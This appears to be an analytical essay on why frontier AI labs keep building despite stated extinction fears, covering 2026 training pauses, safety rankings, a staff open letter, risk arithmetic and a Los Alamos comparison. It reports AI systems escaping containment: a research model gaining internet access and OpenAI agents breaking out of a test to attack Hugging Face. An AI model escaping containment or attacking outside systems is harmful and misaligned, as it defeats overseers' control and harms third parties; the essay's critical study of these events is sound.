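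Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic also came first in the Summer 2026 index, while the industry as a whole fell short on existential threats. The ranking came less than five months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A company can rank first while its own standards fall if the others do worse. In the same week, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a third-party review had found the leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols.

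The index measures disclosure better than conduct. A company that writes good policies and answers the questionnaire gives the panel more to reward, but the panel can't observe what the company does as a launch date approaches. The institute also campaigns. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and its choice of indicators reflects its concerns. The ranking is still worth considering, but the grades are judgments, so a small difference between two companies means little.

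### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence against the theory is that laboratories have stopped some of their work. OpenAI's framework says that if a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

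OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the July incident, but in its own account it lists the incident as one of two causes and says the two-week pause came afterward. Either way, the company was responding to evidence of danger, not to a rival. Anthropic had said four days earlier that it did not need to pause its own models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

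OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was "Critical" and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. By 11 September the model was on sale. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any model reached this level, but the update was not ready, so the company had to decide what counted as a sufficient safeguard while preparing to launch. As at NASA, the organisation that wanted to go ahead also decided when the problem was solved, although OpenAI made substantial changes before it restarted, whereas NASA had waived its launch constraint flight after flight without fixing the joint.

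OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Two breaches of containment in three months show that the first round of fixes was incomplete. But OpenAI also stopped for a smaller problem than the one in July, which is the opposite of what normalization predicts.

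During the second pause, the company published early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says a company should have to produce such documents before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run. It also calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make safety harder to argue for AI models than for aircraft. A safety case can become a formality, as some of NASA's reviews did, unless someone with no stake in the launch can reject it.

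A pause may also be less of a sacrifice than it seems. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company with such a shortage can use idle training chips to serve customers, though there is no sign that this was the motive. Siddiqui also reports that at a staff meeting Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with rival laboratories, and that agreement might be hard to reach.

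On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's share sale, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted this. Anthropic would also hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The company's weakened policy did not require the delay.

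*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) uses a model to estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. Anthropic continues smaller experiments in the meantime, and other companies have not stopped. The delay therefore does very little to slow the whole field. It could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model more secure, a benefit the estimate doesn't measure.

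### What outsiders cannot see

Comparing the companies is difficult because they disclose different amounts. OpenAI supplies much of the evidence on both sides, since it had the most public failure and then described its pauses in detail. Google DeepMind has a thinner public record, which could mean fewer problems, fewer disclosures or less attention from reporters. Axios wrote in August that every major laboratory had reported recent cyber incidents. A company that reports many incidents may simply be looking harder for them, as the high-reliability organisations did.

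Engineers' warnings are the most important missing evidence. The *Challenger* investigators had NASA's internal memos, but outsiders have few such documents from the laboratories. The frameworks show what a laboratory chose to publish, but not which drafts were stricter, which safety staff objected to a release, or how often managers overruled them. OpenAI's framework requires the company to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The outside assessors could check those records for softened or ignored warnings if the company lets them read past decisions as well as test current models.

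## Why do people who call the danger grave keep building?

Laboratories keep most of their engineers' warnings private, but in 2026 many employees stated their fears in public. Most of them then went back to work on the same models. Many say they take the risk very seriously. They usually say they continue because stopping alone would achieve nothing, or would leave the field to less careful people.

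### How many of the staff are worried?

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and saw "a real risk" that progress would then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing such research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

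akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August the total that Willison (2026) quoted was 1,324. The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, so the concern reached the people who run the research.

Support for the letter among lower-ranking staff is harder to measure. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a tally that Andrew Trask made on the first evening, using headcounts from LinkedIn. By his count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, while the headcount of about 10,000 is far too small to cover the whole company.

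Some worried people may not have signed because they didn't see the statement on its first day or thought it too weak. Signing also reveals less than it seems to, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so their staff risked little by adding their names. The text doesn't mention extinction, and Mowshowitz thinks the organisers kept it vague so that people with different views could sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his name that the world was "locked in a deadly race", while a colleague, Vie McCoy, wrote that she was proud to sign but did not favour stopping.

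Jacob Coxon signed in July as an Anthropic researcher and resigned on 8 September. Pfeiffer and Huo (2026) discussed his reasons on NPR, the American public radio network, in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*. Coxon had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it may kill everyone before the decade is over. The broadcast included an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. Both men had quit, so their views are weak evidence of what the people who stayed think.

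Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon's claim about his colleagues was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The reporter Amrith Ramkumar said in a broadcast carried by Twin Cities PBS that one of Anthropic's top scientists had put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. A 10% chance would mean an expected loss of 800 million lives, four times the figure in the earlier illustration of a researcher with a 2.5% risk.

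Coxon added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Outsiders can't check this. If he is right, judging these people's actions against their public statements is too lenient.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly.

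Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 16,000 staff, according to LinkedIn, so even if all two dozen sources worked there, they would be less than 0.2% of the total. Anxious employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. The article is good evidence that people at both companies are arguing about whether to continue, but "many employees" is the sources' impression. An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff would give an actual figure, and could include a question about why they stay.

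### "Someone else would do it"

An engineer who thinks of leaving can reason that the laboratory will hire somebody else and its rivals will carry on. Gao made the general point in his comment on the staff statement, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and concluding that survival depends on slowing down together. Coxon did leave, but he defends the sincerity of those who stayed. In a television clip transcribed in Grabien's *In the Immediate Future, There's a Chance We Could All Die*, he said they feel compelled to race towards a deadly technology and would love an international body to let them go at a reasonable pace.

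Some of these researchers sound uneasy about succeeding at their work. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

The argument that someone else would do the work anyway is partly right, since one resignation among thousands of staff won't stop a project. But laboratories pay leading researchers millions because the next candidate would not do as well. The replacement also often comes from a rival, which then has its own gap to fill. The field ends up with one fewer skilled person, so leaving slows it down very slightly.

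People who stay often add that they make the laboratory safer. This seems to conflict with the claim that anyone could replace them, but the claims can both be true if the replacement would be equally skilled and less careful. The good they do then depends on acting on that care, for example by objecting to a rushed release. An engineer who never does so can't use this argument to justify staying. A safety researcher has a better case, because if she leaves, the laboratory may build the same model with fewer people looking for faults.

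Each researcher may be right that leaving alone would change little, but the argument also fails if enough of them leave together. Trask counted 546 signers at Anthropic, including the chief executive and several co-founders. If they all stopped work on the same day, the company could not replace them by hiring.

### "Better that careful people lead"

Founders of AI companies have made their own version of the argument. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email later made public in their lawsuit, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with others that December. In 2021, former OpenAI employees who didn't trust OpenAI's leaders to be careful enough founded Anthropic.

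Amodei (2026) gives the fullest statement of the case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He joined the field in 2014 and soon faced the "haunting question" of whether to work in it at all. He decided that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully people build AI, and are not fixed like the odds in a roll of the dice. A careful company could therefore make the overall risk lower than it would be without that company, both through its own models and by pushing rivals to copy its precautions. He calls this pressure on rivals a "race to the top" and says it works through recruitment.

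In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. The American government makes the same argument with fewer qualifications. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

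Amodei is right to compare the world with Anthropic to the world without it. He admits the main difficulty, which is that a company has more influence on its rivals when it is ahead, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record shows that the benefits have outweighed the harm, but he doesn't quantify either.

### A worked illustration

Suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% if a careful laboratory stays out of the race. If it enters, it has a one-in-three chance of leading when the most dangerous systems arrive, and its care would then cut the risk to 15%. The expected benefit is

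⅓ × 5 = 1.7 percentage points

But suppose the careful laboratory's entry also makes everyone hurry, which adds 2 percentage points to the risk no matter who leads. The total risk is then about 20.3%, so the laboratory has made the world slightly more dangerous. For eight billion people, the extra third of a point is an expected loss of about 27 million lives.

Amodei would object that this leaves out the race to the top. If a careful laboratory's example makes its rivals safer too, the risk also falls when one of them leads. In general, entering reduces the overall risk if

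p × c + (1 − p) × d > a

where p is the chance of leading, c is the cut in risk if the laboratory leads, d is the cut if a rival leads, and a is the risk its entry adds. Small changes in any of these can reverse the answer.

| Chance of leading (p) | Cut if it leads (c) | Cut if a rival leads (d) | Risk its entry adds (a) | Effect on overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 5 points | 0 | 2 points | 0.3 points higher |
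| 40% | 5 points | 0 | 2 points | None |
| 50% | 5 points | 0 | 2 points | 0.5 points lower |
| 33% | 5 points | 0 | 1 point | 0.7 points lower |
| 33% | 5 points | 1 point | 2 points | 0.3 points lower |
| 33% | 3 points | 1 point | 2 points | 0.3 points higher |

All these numbers are invented, and real ones would be very hard to get. The chance of leading is perhaps the easiest to estimate, since outsiders can compare today's models, but nobody knows which company will be ahead when it matters. To measure how much a company's care reduces the risk, we would need to know how likely a catastrophe is with and without that care, and there have been no catastrophes from which to estimate this.

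The added risk is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what everyone else would have done. If Anthropic had never existed, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made that company faster, safer, or both. Other laboratories adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own, which is some evidence for the race to the top. But they also had to respond to its products, which is evidence that Anthropic increased competitive pressure, and there is no common unit for comparing the two effects.

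The people making these estimates mostly run the companies, and founders tend to think well of their own judgment. Any laboratory can also argue that it should build because it is the careful one, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded as safer alternatives to existing laboratories. Suppose three companies enter for this reason, and each adds 2 points to the risk. Even if all three are careful and one of them is certain to lead, having a careful leader lowers the risk by 5 points, while the three entries raise it by 6.

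### Amodei's call for binding rules

If every laboratory had to take the same precautions, a careful one would no longer fall behind by taking them. Amodei moved towards this position during 2026. He had thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

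Amodei had changed his mind by September because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He now thought that even one or two extra years, if researchers used them well, could greatly reduce the risk.

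His September plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to what its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies.

In November he proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the field. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

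The case for starting with evaluators depends on what kind of problem the companies face. Suppose a company values a joint slowdown at 4, an all-out race at 2, and slowing down alone at 1. If it values racing alone at 5, it will race whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and only an enforceable rule will help. But if it values racing alone at only 3, because the winner might die in the catastrophe too, it will slow down once it is sure that its rival will. Inspectors whom both companies trust might be enough to give it that assurance.

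Coxon's description of his colleagues fits the second case. Amodei's request for laws suggests that he doesn't want to rely on it. He also says that companies may need government support because competitors who agree to limit their work can break antitrust law. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws nevertheless urged the laboratories to coordinate now and said this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

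Critics have attacked the essays on several grounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, instead of arguing for it. The complaint is fair. The case for taking part depends on Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but, like the Serbelloni group in 1972, he doesn't say what evidence would convince him.

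Other critics look at what the company does. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. A company can sincerely want a limit on the pace of development and still keep up with its rivals until there is one, so the finding doesn't prove hypocrisy. But it does mean that Amodei's essays had not yet slowed his own company much, and the six-week training delay he announced later that month was a small step.

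The Toda Peace Institute objects that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for a danger on this scale, and wants the United Nations to help decide which systems are too dangerous. A wider body would have more legitimacy, but it would probably take longer to set up, and Amodei was worried about the next year.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction, thinks the staff statement was too timid. He says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90%, and that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed this way about its safety. Mowshowitz replies that fewer people would have signed a blunter statement. He may be right, but the public learns less about what the signers believe from milder wording, and Bessent's argument against pausing is easier to accept when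 the danger sounds manageable.

### Los Alamos after Germany's defeat

Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, faced a similar choice during the Second World War. Many had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who arrived in early 1944, disliked the idea of such a weapon but thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using one.

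By his own account, Rotblat was shocked that March when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Towards the end of the year, the head of the British team told him that Germany had given up its bomb project. Rotblat no longer had a reason to be there, so he asked to leave and did so on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit Los Alamos on grounds of conscience.

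Most of his colleagues did not have the same information. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but officials did not spread the news widely. The better test of the others came in May 1945, when Germany surrendered and hardly anyone left, though nobody could still fear a German bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, later testified that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed things up than in the period that followed.

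In a 1985 article, Rotblat described why scientists had stayed on the project. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed the project should stop but feared for their careers. He believed all these groups had a social conscience, and that the majority of scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

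Some at Los Alamos had an argument much like Amodei's. When the physicist Robert Wilson called a meeting there about the bomb's effect on civilisation, Oppenheimer argued that they should finish the weapon because the world needed to know about it before setting up the United Nations. This persuaded Wilson at the time, but he later wished he had left when Germany fell, and recalled that people around him were not thinking about leaving. Richard Feynman said in a 1981 interview that he had joined because of the German threat and that it never occurred to him to reconsider when the threat ended.

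Staying was not obviously wrong, because the war with Japan was still killing thousands of people a day and a scientist could honestly conclude that the bomb would shorten it. Feynman's admission is more troubling because he kept working after his original reason for joining had disappeared, without reaching that conclusion or any other.

AI researchers have less excuse for missing such a change, since they can see their rivals' products and the news about them. But a person who joined a laboratory to keep it careful could easily miss when it stops being careful, especially if standards slip a little at a time. They would be helped by writing down in advance what would make them leave and showing it to a friend.

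Rotblat's departure had little influence at Los Alamos. He had agreed not to discuss his reasons, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Coxon was free to explain himself, and his resignation post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The post didn't stop Anthropic either, but it introduced the risk to people who had never heard of it. Someone who considers only how easily the laboratory could replace them overlooks this effect.

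### Neglect or a collective-action problem?

In a collective-action problem, everyone would be better off if they all changed course, but nobody gains by doing so alone. An engineer who puts the risk at 10% and keeps working may face such a problem. She would give up a great deal by leaving and would barely lower the risk, so staying doesn't by itself show that she gives the danger less attention than she should, given her beliefs.

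It becomes neglect when she also uses the race as an excuse not to do things she could do alone. She can tell colleagues and the public what she believes, refuse a project that seems reckless, ask to move to safety work, or support rules that would slow her own company. None of these depends on what a rival does. If she really thinks there is a one-in-ten chance her work will help kill everyone, doing none of them is hard to defend, even if she is right that resigning would be futile.

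Signing the staff statement is a start, but it took a few minutes and her employer probably approved. Coxon gave up his job, although that was easier for him than for someone with a family to support or a visa tied to their job.

Chief executives have a weaker case for saying they are trapped, because there are few of them. An engineer can't arrange an agreement among five companies, but Amodei and Altman can at least try, and both said in 2026 that the field might have to slow down. A company should also take the precautions that would barely weaken its competitive position, keep the promises it has made, and support binding rules that would cost it money. Anthropic has done some of this, but it dropped its promise to pause before any rival had forced it to choose.

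The people with the most power to end the race tend to point to one another. The signers turned to the American government, whose Treasury secretary pointed to China, while the state lawmakers turned back to the laboratories. Amodei reports some progress, in that the White House has agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. If evaluators inside several laboratories can one day confirm that all of them have slowed down, it will be much easier to tell which companies had raced only because the others did.
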